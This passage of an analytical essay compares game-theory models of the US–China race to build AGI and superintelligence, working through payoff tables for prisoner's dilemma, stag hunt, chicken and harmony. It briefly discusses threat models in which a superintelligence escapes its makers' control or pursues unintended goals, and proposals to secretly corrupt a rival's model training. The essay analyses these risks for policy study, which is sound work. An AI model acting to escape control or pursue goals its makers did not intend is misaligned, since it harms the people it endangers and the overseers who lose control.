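and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if c is the larger. In the example speed wins 0.2 × 80 = 16. When c is 10, racing alone pays 66 and mutual restraint pays 60, so each country races. When c is 25, racing alone pays only 51, and a country that trusts its rival holds back.

If the rival is already racing, both sides face c whether or not the other side races too, so racing gains 16 however large the catastrophe is. A larger c therefore never makes unilateral restraint attractive in the model, and trust still matters after the game has become a stag hunt.

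RAND's table also yields the confidence threshold, although the report doesn't calculate it. P − S is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and adding R − T to it gives exactly c, so

q* = (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

With c at 25, the threshold is 16/25, or 64 percent. With c at 17, the game is already a stag hunt, but the threshold is 94 percent, so a government that has just moved from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt will behave much as it did before. Modest trust is enough only when c is several times the gain from speed.

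The type of game depends less on the size of the prize than on how much of it a country can gain by accelerating. If accelerating barely helps, with x at 0.45, it gains only 4, and even a cost of 10 gives a stag hunt with a threshold of 40 percent. An official who believes that AGI will be worth a fortune to whoever gets it first could still reject the prisoner's dilemma if they think skimping on safety saves little time. Sharing the benefits can also produce a stag hunt. If the country that finishes second could expect 60 instead of 20, accelerating would gain 8, and a cost of 10 would give a stag hunt with a threshold of 80 percent.

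In this model, holding back means developing AGI at the baseline pace, not banning it. AGI arrives whatever the countries choose, but at the baseline pace it arrives without the shared loss. The result therefore applies to slower, safer development. Modelling the view that AGI would be dangerous at any pace would require a different payoff table.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two governments agree on all the numbers. If Washington puts c at 25 and Beijing puts it at 10, Beijing has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma and Washington those of a stag hunt, so both race. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize common knowledge of the risks as well as verification. A repeated version of their model also includes the gains from AI on the way to AGI.

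Abraham and colleagues' most consequential assumption may be that c is the same whether one country races or both do. They list relaxing it as a possible extension. Suppose that a second racer adds 20 to c. If c starts at 10, mutual racing yields 30, less than the 34 from holding back alone, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken. If c starts at 25, mutual racing yields 15, less than the 19 from holding back alone, and the stag hunt becomes harmony. They call chicken generally unrealistic within their model, since it would need conditions such as an accelerated race that did the world net good. But that conclusion follows from keeping c fixed, so someone who thinks two reckless projects are much more dangerous than one has no reason to accept it.

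### How likely a catastrophe has to be

RAND's c combines how bad a catastrophe would be with how likely it is. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, treats severity and likelihood separately. The post responds to Hunter Ash, who argued that nobody would keep an agreement to stop unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%", because a rival that secretly built a controllable superintelligence would win outright.

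In the post's model, W is the payoff from winning with an AI that stays under control, L is the payoff from losing to a rival's controlled AI, and D is the payoff if the winner loses control. L and D are negative, and p is the probability that the winner loses control. If both countries build, each has an even chance of winning. The post sets L equal to −W, on the reasoning that the winner takes from the loser whatever it gains. The payoffs are then:

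- R = 0, because nobody builds and nothing changes
- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- P = pD, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out
- S = (1 − p)L + pD

Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when T is below 0, which means that the expected loss from doom, p|D|, exceeds the expected gain from victory, (1 − p)W. Rearranging gives the switch point:

p > W / (W + |D|)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of doom exceeds 50 percent, which is roughly Ash's figure. The threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post's author, who teaches philosophy, considers nine to one a conservative ratio.

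L does not appear in the formula, even though fear of losing to China is the usual reason for racing. Whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on comparing T with R, and in both of those outcomes the rival is not building, so a country can't lose to it. However bad defeat would be, it therefore cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

The value of L does change how much trust the stag hunt requires. Lowering L reduces S twice as much as P, because a country that holds back alone is sure to lose the race, while each country has an even chance if both race. The table below, calculated from the post's model with W at 10 and D at −90, compares the post's assumption about losing with the view that subjection to a rival would be as bad as doom.

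| Chance that the winner loses control | Threshold if losing costs 10 | Threshold if losing costs 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none (prisoner's dilemma) | none (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 11% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

At an 11 percent chance of doom the game is a stag hunt, as the post argues, but a government would still have to be 90 percent sure that its rival would cooperate before doing so itself, or 98 percent sure if it considered defeat as bad as extinction. Ash was wrong about the type of game but had a point about secret building. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post also quotes, wrote in 2024 that any arms control equilibrium would be "extremely unstable" because breaking out would be so easy. His argument is also partly about confidence in the rival, so showing that the game becomes a stag hunt at a 10 percent chance of doom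 doesn't answer it. The post concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part.

A strong favourite may not want a mutual pause. With these numbers, if one country expects to win four races in five, mutual racing is worth 6(1 − p) − 90p to that country. This is positive when p is below about 6 percent, so the favourite would rather race and has the preferences of a deadlock game, while the underdog would still welcome a pause. The post mentions this possibility in a footnote, but it deserves more prominence in a contest that one country leads.

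The model also assumes that the first superintelligence decides the outcome, so the loser's AI can do no harm. The post's author pointed out in the comments that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, harmony would become possible. If both systems are built, each has an independent 20 percent chance of escaping control, and either escape is fatal, then mutual racing carries a 36 percent chance of doom and is worth −32.4. Holding back while the rival races is worth −26, because only one dangerous system exists. A government would therefore do better to stop even if it knew that its rival would not. As with RAND's shared cost, much depends on whether a second racer adds to the total danger.

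### A leader and a laggard

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the two countries differ in strength and let the danger depend on who wins. Each country either races towards superintelligence or pauses. The payoffs depend on:

- the capability gap, which is the leader's head start in computing power, research and wealth
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1 and leaves a country that loses safely with 1 − W
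- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result depend less on the gap and more on luck
- the safety level, which is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races

A racing country that wins therefore has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Racing also multiplies its odds of beating a pausing rival by about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

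Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe such as a permanent loss of control. These figures make 15 percent plausible, but it can't be derived from them. They also don't separate the risk that racing adds from the risk that would remain after a pause, whereas the model assumes a pause removes all of it. At 15 percent, with two equal countries and a winner who takes everything, a mutual pause becomes stable when C exceeds 1.6. That threshold would be 2.9 if racing carried a 5 percent risk, and 0.6 if it carried a 30 percent risk.

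The model has four "worlds", which differ in which pairs of choices are stable. In *preemption* both countries race. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma and cases in which one country would pause if it could count on the other to do the same, but the other races regardless. In *trust*, which is the stag hunt, it is stable either for both to pause or for both to race. In *safe harmony* both pause. In *subversion* the leader pauses and the laggard races.

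The next table shows where each world lies. The values are calculations from the paper's formulas, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 62% | C below 2.2 | 2.2 to 6.4 | never | above 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

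When the two countries are equals, trust decides the outcome over a wide range of C, and the trust needed falls quickly as C rises. At a C of 2, each country would have to be about 79 percent sure that the other won't cut corners, and at a C of 5, about 20 percent. A smaller winner's advantage or more uncertainty lowers the boundaries of this range. With σ at 0.2, the range starts at a C of about 0.8, because cutting corners improves a country's chance of winning less when luck plays a larger part.

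A 2025 article in Lawfare argued that racing would be against both countries' interests even if neither had a clear lead. In this model, the two countries most need to trust each other when the contest is close. Equal countries need trust unless C is above 8.9, but with a gap of 0.2 the threshold falls to 3.6.

Subversion has no counterpart in the games between equals. With a gap of 0.2 and a C of 2, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38 percent and its expected payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.21, even after allowing for the catastrophe it might cause. The leader knows this and pauses anyway, because it still has a 62 percent chance of a safe win and an expected payoff of 0.51. Racing would raise its chance of winning, but its victory would then carry the 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and its expected payoff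 would fall to 0.45.

If the United States is the leader, then, it might rationally hold back while China pushed on. Better communication wouldn't help, because China would race even if it were certain of American restraint, but changing China's payoffs would. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) makes a similar diagnosis without the model. It argues that China will not accept an agreement to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. In the model's terms, a mutual pause that preserves an 88 percent chance for the leader gives the laggard little worth protecting. But the model's capability gap has no units, so an American lead of seven or eight months can't be used to determine whether the two countries are in the trust row of the table or the subversion row.

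In the formulas, somebody always wins the race, and if both countries pause, one of them wins it safely. A mutual pause is therefore closer to RAND's baseline pace than to a moratorium under which nobody builds superintelligence. Suppose instead that a pause stopped development, and that each country valued the status quo halfway between a safe win and a safe loss. A lone racer would then be certain to win, and for equally matched countries the switch from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt would come at a C of 2.3 instead of 1.6. A stable moratorium is still possible, but it requires a greater fear of catastrophe than the published thresholds imply. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but it cannot fully represent that uncertainty because the model has no outcome in which superintelligence never arrives.

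Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Members of the institute commented on drafts, and the Research Foundation Flanders funded the work. Readers can check the algebra themselves, but the ties to the institute are a reason to examine closely the assumptions that favour a moratorium, such as the assumption that a pause is perfectly safe and still delivers the prize to someone.

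Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is currently limited. They expect it to grow, because open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes since 2023 suggest that people take the danger more seriously. But much of that evidence concerns researchers and the American public, whereas C in the model is the cost as each government sees it, and the laggard's view matters at least as much as the leader's.

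### The stag hunt argued in words

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also concludes that the race is a stag hunt, but without using formulas. It tries to refute the case for an American crash programme, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project, using that case's own assumptions. Supporters of such a programme assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, enough even to overcome nuclear deterrence, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and identify three dangers that follow from them.

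The first danger is war. If an American project threatened to remove China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, China would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. A limited strike, perhaps by cyberattack, might seem less risky than waiting. Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because China would keep pace if its spies could steal the work and would have more reason to attack if they couldn't. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, a shorter statement of the argument, suggests that AI might disable a nuclear deterrent through superhuman cyberattacks, for example. The danger may exist even without a real technical advantage, since Patell and Guest note that the perception of a severe enough threat could by itself make preventive action more likely.

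The next risk is loss of control. An advantage over every other military is plausible only if AI improves extremely fast, since slower progress would let other countries catch up or intervene. But the same speed would leave little time to work out how to control the system, and a system that could defeat any army would threaten the country that built it. Finally, even if the country could control a superintelligence, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their compatriots as well as over foreigners, which would make a coup easier.

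Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state which expects its rival to hold back has no reason to build superintelligence, so the game is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that states care above all about survival. Such a state gains nothing from dominating a rival that poses no threat, so any appreciable danger makes it prefer R to T. If it also values victory, the LessWrong formula applies again, and even an appreciable danger leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is below W/(W + |D|).

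Even a state that wants only to survive may be tempted to race if it doubts that restraint will last. Suppose that racing against a restrained rival carries a 10 percent risk of ruin, while a mutual pause begun in good faith has a 15 percent chance of collapsing later and leaving the rival in control. Racing is then the safer choice, even if everyone agrees that the rival is now holding back. Katzke and Futerman compare racing with restraint that lasts, and much of their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about whether restraint would last.

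The third danger may also matter less to decision-makers than to the country. A president or party leader who expected to control the superintelligence might see concentrated power as a benefit. Katzke and Futerman develop this part of the argument mainly for the United States, where the loss would be liberal democracy. The argument gives less reason to think that T is low for the Chinese leadership, though any ruling group could fear losing control of such a system to one of its own factions.

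The paper's conclusion about trust is stronger than its example supports. In the example, the United States sees a 90 percent chance that it could control superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Loss of control and Chinese dominance are assumed to be equally bad. Building carries a 10 percent risk of ruin and holding back a 20 percent risk, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would too.

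The paper's illustrative payoff table implies a much lower threshold, but only after a correction. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, the table shows a harmony game, because a state whose rival races gets 2 for holding back and 1 for racing too. Swapping the two off-diagonal cells gives the intended stag hunt, with a threshold of one ninth, or 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be "far from perfect", which fits a threshold of 11 percent much better than one of 90 percent.

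They reason that the required confidence falls as the gap between the payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This holds in the RAND model, where the gap is c, but it need not hold in general. The decisive advantage that makes a race so dangerous also makes S, the payoff from restraint when the rival races, very low, which raises the required confidence.

Inspections often fail because a country that reveals enough to prove its compliance may also reveal military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified this trade-off as the main obstacle to arms control. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is unusually well suited to verification, because it would need enormous data centres that rivals could observe from outside, and because no economy yet depends on it. They acknowledge that this would change if developers could spread training across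 many sites or needed far less computing power.

Babic and Wong (2026), writing in Fortune, also call AI competition a stag hunt. Their stag is partly the joint prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one country overestimates the threat from the other. They argue that countries can gain more by cooperating than by working alone. This shows only that R exceeds P, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. In accident prevention, plausibly neither country would exploit the other's restraint, because a country gains little by misjudging its rival. It doesn't follow that neither would exploit the other's pause in building the most advanced models.

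The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) make the broader claim, in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Even in a stag hunt, restraint is rational only for a state that is confident enough that its rival will also show restraint. The claim therefore depends on the argument in their companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

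If that is right, it may matter more than the type of game. NIPP (2026), an American national security think tank, takes the opposite view of Chinese motives, arguing that Beijing favours international AI arms control because it knows it is behind and intends to cheat while the rule of law keeps the United States compliant. That would put T above R for China. NIPP's historical parallels, German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements, show that governments sometimes sign in bad faith, but they don't show what the Chinese government wants. An agreement that exposed cheating early enough for the other side to resume development would prevent China from obtaining T. Even a government with a prisoner's dilemma ranking would then accept restraint, as it would under a verified joint pause. If audits can't catch cheating in time, Martin and Kelly's case depends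 on NIPP being wrong about China.

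## Sabotage, threats and the case for chicken

The contest is chicken only if each government would rather lose to its rival than have both of them race. Johnson and most other defenders of the race reject that ranking, and the simple formal models of the AI race can't produce it either.

### How much danger a second racer adds

RAND's payoff table and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* both assume that a second racer does not increase the danger. Under that assumption, a country whose rival is already racing always gains by racing too, so the game can't be chicken.

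In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a second racer adds much less danger than the first. With two equal countries and the settings used earlier, a lone racer has an 82 percent chance of winning and then a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the overall risk is 12.3 percent. If both race, the winner is certain to have cut corners, and the risk rises by only 2.7 points to 15 percent. None of the paper's four worlds is chicken, and the formulas in its appendix rule chicken out completely, because any catastrophe bad enough to make a country give way to a racer is also bad enough to stop that country from racing alone.

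The following illustration, which is not part of any of these papers, relaxes RAND's assumption. Let c1 be the catastrophe cost to each country if one races, c2 the cost if both do, and g the amount that racing adds to a country's expected prize. In RAND's formulas g is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The payoffs are then:

- T = R + g − c1
- P = R − c2
- S = R − g − c1

Racing is the better choice against a restrained rival if g is greater than c1, and against a racing rival if g is greater than c2 − c1, the danger that the second racer adds. These two comparisons produce all four games.

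| | g is above c2 − c1 | g is below c2 − c1 |
|---|---|---|
| **g is above c1** | prisoner's dilemma | chicken |
| **g is below c1** | stag hunt | harmony |

RAND's example with an extra cost of 20 for a second racer is a game of chicken. With g at 16, c1 at 10 and c2 at 30, racing alone yields 66, mutual restraint 60, holding back alone 34 and mutual racing 30.

The game depends on both the total danger and how much of it each racer adds. If c2 stays at 30 but the first racer accounts for 15 of it, g exceeds both c1 and c2 − c1, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the first racer accounts for 25, the game is a stag hunt. Three officials who agree on how dangerous a two-way race would be could therefore still see three different games, and recommend different policies, if they disagree about how much of the danger comes from the first racer.

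Chicken requires g to be more than c1 and less than c2 − c1, which is possible only if two racers are more than twice as dangerous as one. Two projects that fail independently don't meet this condition. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100 and each project has a 10 percent chance of causing one, c1 is 10 and c2 is 19. For the game to be chicken, competition has to make each project more dangerous than it would be alone, or create a new danger between the two countries.

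### What could make a two-way race worse than defeat

A close race might lead both sides to cut more safety work. A country racing alone can use part of its lead for testing, while two closely matched countries may feel they can't spare the time. If competition raised each project's risk in the last example from 10 to 20 percent, c2 would be 36, and any g between 10 and 26 would make the game chicken.

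Some research supports this. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that fierce rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as systems become more capable. In the laboratory race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people's willingness to take risks depended on their opponent's earlier choices and on whether they were ahead or behind. One side's recklessness could therefore make the other more reckless, which is the sort of interaction chicken requires.

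Other costs of racing fit less well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. But that cooperation could end as soon as one of them started racing, in which case the loss would belong in c1 and make a stag hunt more likely.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider the objection that once a rival is racing, joining in adds only slightly to the risk (c2 − c1 is small) and substantially reduces the rival's chance of a decisive advantage. They reply that no rival is certain to race, that a country can make its rival substantially less likely to race by holding back, and that it has other ways to stop a rival that does race.

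The claim that restraint encourages restraint is reasonable in a stag hunt, but in chicken one side's restraint encourages the other to race. Anyone who answers the objection by insisting that c2 − c1 is very large therefore risks describing a game of chicken, in which they can no longer use this claim in their reply.

Two racers might also be more likely to fight a war, but this would make the contest chicken only if war were much more likely with two projects than with one. The argument about preventive war in *The Manhattan Trap* requires only one project. Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent, and a lone racer could cause the same fear. The country that has held back might even have more reason to attack, since it has no project of its own that could catch up.

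The remaining possibility is that losing would be bearable. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Brundage, argues that AGI would not give any country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, or a perfect defence against them. The task is too complex, nobody could test a solution under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys or new ways of delivering its weapons. So even a country with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Governments could also prepare for defeat. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make itself more resilient and learn to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the race takes.

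Both arguments imply a higher S, but they also imply that victory is less valuable. Chicken requires a prize worth taking a risk for as well as a defeat that the loser can tolerate. In the example with c1 at 10 and c2 at 30, raising the value of finishing second from 20 to 60 cuts g from 16 to 8. That is below c1, so neither country is tempted to race and the game becomes harmony.

In chicken, each country would race if the other held back, but hold back if the other raced. Both conditions are hard to meet together, even if holding back means building nothing, so that a milder defeat doesn't reduce the temptation to race against a restrained rival. Suppose, in the LessWrong post's model, that victory is worth 10, doom is worth −90, and either country's AI can independently cause doom. The range of risks that produces chicken then depends on how bad it is to lose.

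| Cost of losing to a rival's controlled AI | Chance of doom per project that gives chicken |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 5 to 10 percent |
| 5 | about 8 to 10 percent |
| 10 | none |
| 90 (as bad as doom) | none |

Above 10 percent, a country is no longer tempted to race alone. Below the lower end of each range, it would rather race than let its rival win. Extra corner-cutting would widen these ranges, but without it the game is chicken only if defeat is mild and the danger is at a fairly specific level.

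Many people who write about the race think governments fear defeat too much for any of this to apply. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both know that the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The term comes from *The Suicide Region*, in which Tan models when rivals choose to deploy AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a similar prediction by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were lagging behind a rival. Officials with that preference would rank P above S, as in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Chicken requires the opposite preference, which disarmament campaigners expressed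 by reversing the slogan to "better red than dead".

### Resolve and the danger of a bluff

The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared the two games in a 1971 essay, *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics*. He associated the prisoner's dilemma with arms races and the security dilemma, and chicken with international crises. In the prisoner's dilemma, two governments would both like to cooperate but can't rely on each other to. In chicken, each is trying to prevail, and the outcome depends on resolve, meaning how much risk of disaster a government will accept before it concedes.

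A reputation for standing firm can therefore win a player the contest in chicken, though it gains them nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. A government could make retreat difficult by publicly staking its prestige on victory, or by building an AI programme so large and popular that no leader could cancel it.

The rival has to see such a commitment before it makes one of its own. A secret project can't frighten the rival into giving way, so a government that thought it was playing chicken would want to advertise its determination to race, though it might still hide the technical details.

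The main danger in chicken is that each side expects the other to give way. If both race, at least one has usually misjudged its rival, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma two governments can end up racing even when each has judged the other correctly. With the payoffs above (66, 60, 30 and 34), a government should race if it puts the chance that its rival will hold back above 40 percent. If both put it at 50 percent, both race and get 30, the worst outcome for each.

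If the disaster is worse and c2 rises from 30 to 50, the payoff from mutual racing is only 10, and before it races, a government needs to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will hold back. But the worse disaster may also make the government surer of this, because it assumes no sane rival would risk such an outcome, and the rival can reason in the same way.

Snyder later studied how governments had behaved in actual crises. He and Paul Diesing tested several theories of bargaining against sixteen case studies for a book published in 1977 (Zagare 2018, *The Deterrence Project*). Those cases are a better guide to a confrontation over one AI project than to the whole AI race, because a crisis reaches a decisive point and one side can visibly back down. A country developing AI makes thousands of decisions over several years, and giving way might mean only a smaller budget.

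The two games can also describe different parts of the same rivalry. Löchel and Tang (2024), in *Great Power Rivalry in the 21st Century*, treat US–China competition in trade and technology, including AI, as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and military conflict as a game of chicken in which the players move in turn. In their analysis, the military game matters only if the economic one has ended in hostility, which they think has happened. On this view, a race modeled as a prisoner's dilemma could still lead to a crisis modeled as chicken. They expect a long latent conflict and consider open war much less likely, because both countries have so much to lose.

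### Threats to stop a rival's project

A country could start such a crisis by attacking the other's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (a technology executive) base a proposal on the threat of such attacks. They argue that if a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The rivals might first secretly corrupt a model's training and, if that failed, bomb the computers. Knowing this, no state could expect to win by racing ahead.

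The three call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it already exists, because AI projects are vulnerable and rivals have many ways to damage them. To make it more stable, they want the major powers to monitor one another's projects, explain in advance how they would escalate, and put large computing sites far from cities.

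A believable threat of sabotage would change the payoffs of the race. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 66 from racing alone and 60 from mutual restraint. If sabotage would leave the lone racer with 46, a 30 percent chance of sabotage makes the expected payoffs equal, and any higher chance makes restraint the better response to a restrained rival. The ability to sabotage also raises S, the payoff to a country that holds back while its rival races, because that country can now disrupt its rival's effort. MAIM could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

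Carrying out the threat, however, does resemble chicken. If the United States races, China has to decide whether to attack the project. China wants Washington to accept the loss of the project, while Washington wants China to tolerate the project. If neither backs down, they may go to war. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful attack without a war restores China's payoff to 60, while accepting defeat gives 34 and war gives −100. China should then attack only if the chance of war is below about 16 percent. If accepting defeat gave −50 instead, that threshold would rise to about 69 percent.

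The two parts of the case for chicken are in tension. A government will give way in the race only if it can tolerate defeat, but the more easily it can tolerate defeat, the less reason it has to risk war to prevent it. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, China's threat to attack becomes harder to believe. The threat is easy to believe if defeat would be worse than war, but China then has no reason to give way. Signals of American restraint would also matter most for preventing a war in that case.

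Threats of preventive war may not be the only way to keep the race stable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. If governments rely on threats, much depends on whether the threat of small attacks would be enough to deter a rival. A cyberattack that delayed a project by a few weeks would carry less risk of war than a missile strike, but a country that expected only a few weeks' delay might race anyway.

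Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, points out that a government can't easily deter cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations by threatening punishment if it may not know who was responsible. That makes attacking an AI project less risky, and so makes the threat in MAIM more believable. The same uncertainty could also lead a government to wrongly blame another country for an accident and retaliate.

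Mueller divides the ways of averting an attack into making it unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the potential attacker. MAIM depends on both countries' AI projects remaining vulnerable, but each country has an interest in protecting its own by strengthening its defences or hiding its facilities. If one succeeded, racing alone would become attractive again, so its rival might attack before the protection was complete.

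The saboteur also has to know what to attack and when. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments are unsure what their rivals' AI can do. A country might then attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. They are explaining why arms control is difficult, but an attacker choosing a target would also have trouble telling the two uses apart.

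Kreps suggests that a faster, more open race might be more stable because it would shorten the period of uncertainty. Brundage thinks speed is itself a cause of the danger. For MAIM, openness would help rivals judge when a threat was necessary, but speed would leave them less time to make one and negotiate.

The Lowy Institute article makes a more basic objection. It argues that if the advantage of being first is large enough, each side will launch an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from deploying one. Fear of sabotage could give a country another reason to finish quickly. But this objection assumes that the country can finish before its rival stops it, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that it usually can't.

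### From mutual sabotage to cooperation

In MAIM, the fear of sabotage is supposed to prevent a race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which sabotage happens despite that fear. The United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other, so mutual sabotage replaces mutual racing as the outcome both would like to escape.

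Root then makes the game more realistic by adding, in turn, the chance that AGI will produce "wonder weapons" (weapons powerful enough to upset the military balance), repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the competition more intense and the situation less stable.

The result for repetition is the most surprising, because repeated play often helps players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. A country that cheats in one round can expect its rival to punish it in the next, but only if the rival is still able to. A country that might lose its power to retaliate after a single breakthrough by its rival has much less reason to rely on future rounds and more reason to act first.

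Cooperation becomes possible only at the last stage, when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. These include misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Root concludes that such risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

The distinction between c1 and c2 helps explain why. If a country that presses ahead faces much of the accumulated risk even when the other holds back, T can fall below R and the game can become a stag hunt. If most of the risk appears only when both press ahead, the game can become chicken, and each country will still hope that the other stops first.

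Root's form of cooperation would support nonproliferation, keeping dangerous AI from spreading to more countries and groups. Washington and Beijing could agree on that while continuing to race each other.

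## Models with leads, timing and repeated choices

The contest between the United States and China is likely to last for years, and each country can change its pace when it learns something about the other. This can make restraint easier or harder, depending largely on whether a country can respond to its rival before the race is over.

### Trading safety for speed

Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the best performance wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose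 rival wins safely gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 gets 0, the same as in a disaster.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extended this model to states. If two states know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by 0.9. A lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.67 and a 33 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.3 the chance is 67 percent, and with no lead disaster is certain. The leader doesn't choose a higher safety level because the laggard would then want to overtake it. At a lead of 0.6, the laggard could overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.07, and it would rather lose to a fairly safe rival than win at that risk.

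Knowing more about a rival can therefore raise the danger. The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from the same formulas, when enmity is 0.9 and each state's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum.

| Maximum capability | Neither state knows either capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |

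States are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them. How the last two columns compare depends on how widely capabilities vary. When each state knows only its own capability, a strong one assumes it is probably ahead and takes care, so disasters come mostly from races between two weak states. When both capabilities are public, any close race is dangerous, including one between two strong states.

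In the 2016 model, the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, with a "decisiveness" parameter for how much a small lead improves the odds. Revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but leads them to cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. The second effect is stronger only when small leads matter a lot. In one of their examples, revealing capabilities is more dangerous than concealing them once decisiveness passes 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

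Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States couldn't check, believed it was behind, and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved that the Soviet Union had a small lead, and it turned a low-priority American programme into a race. These cases show how the effects could work, but the researchers chose them to fit the model, and satellites posed little danger to the world.

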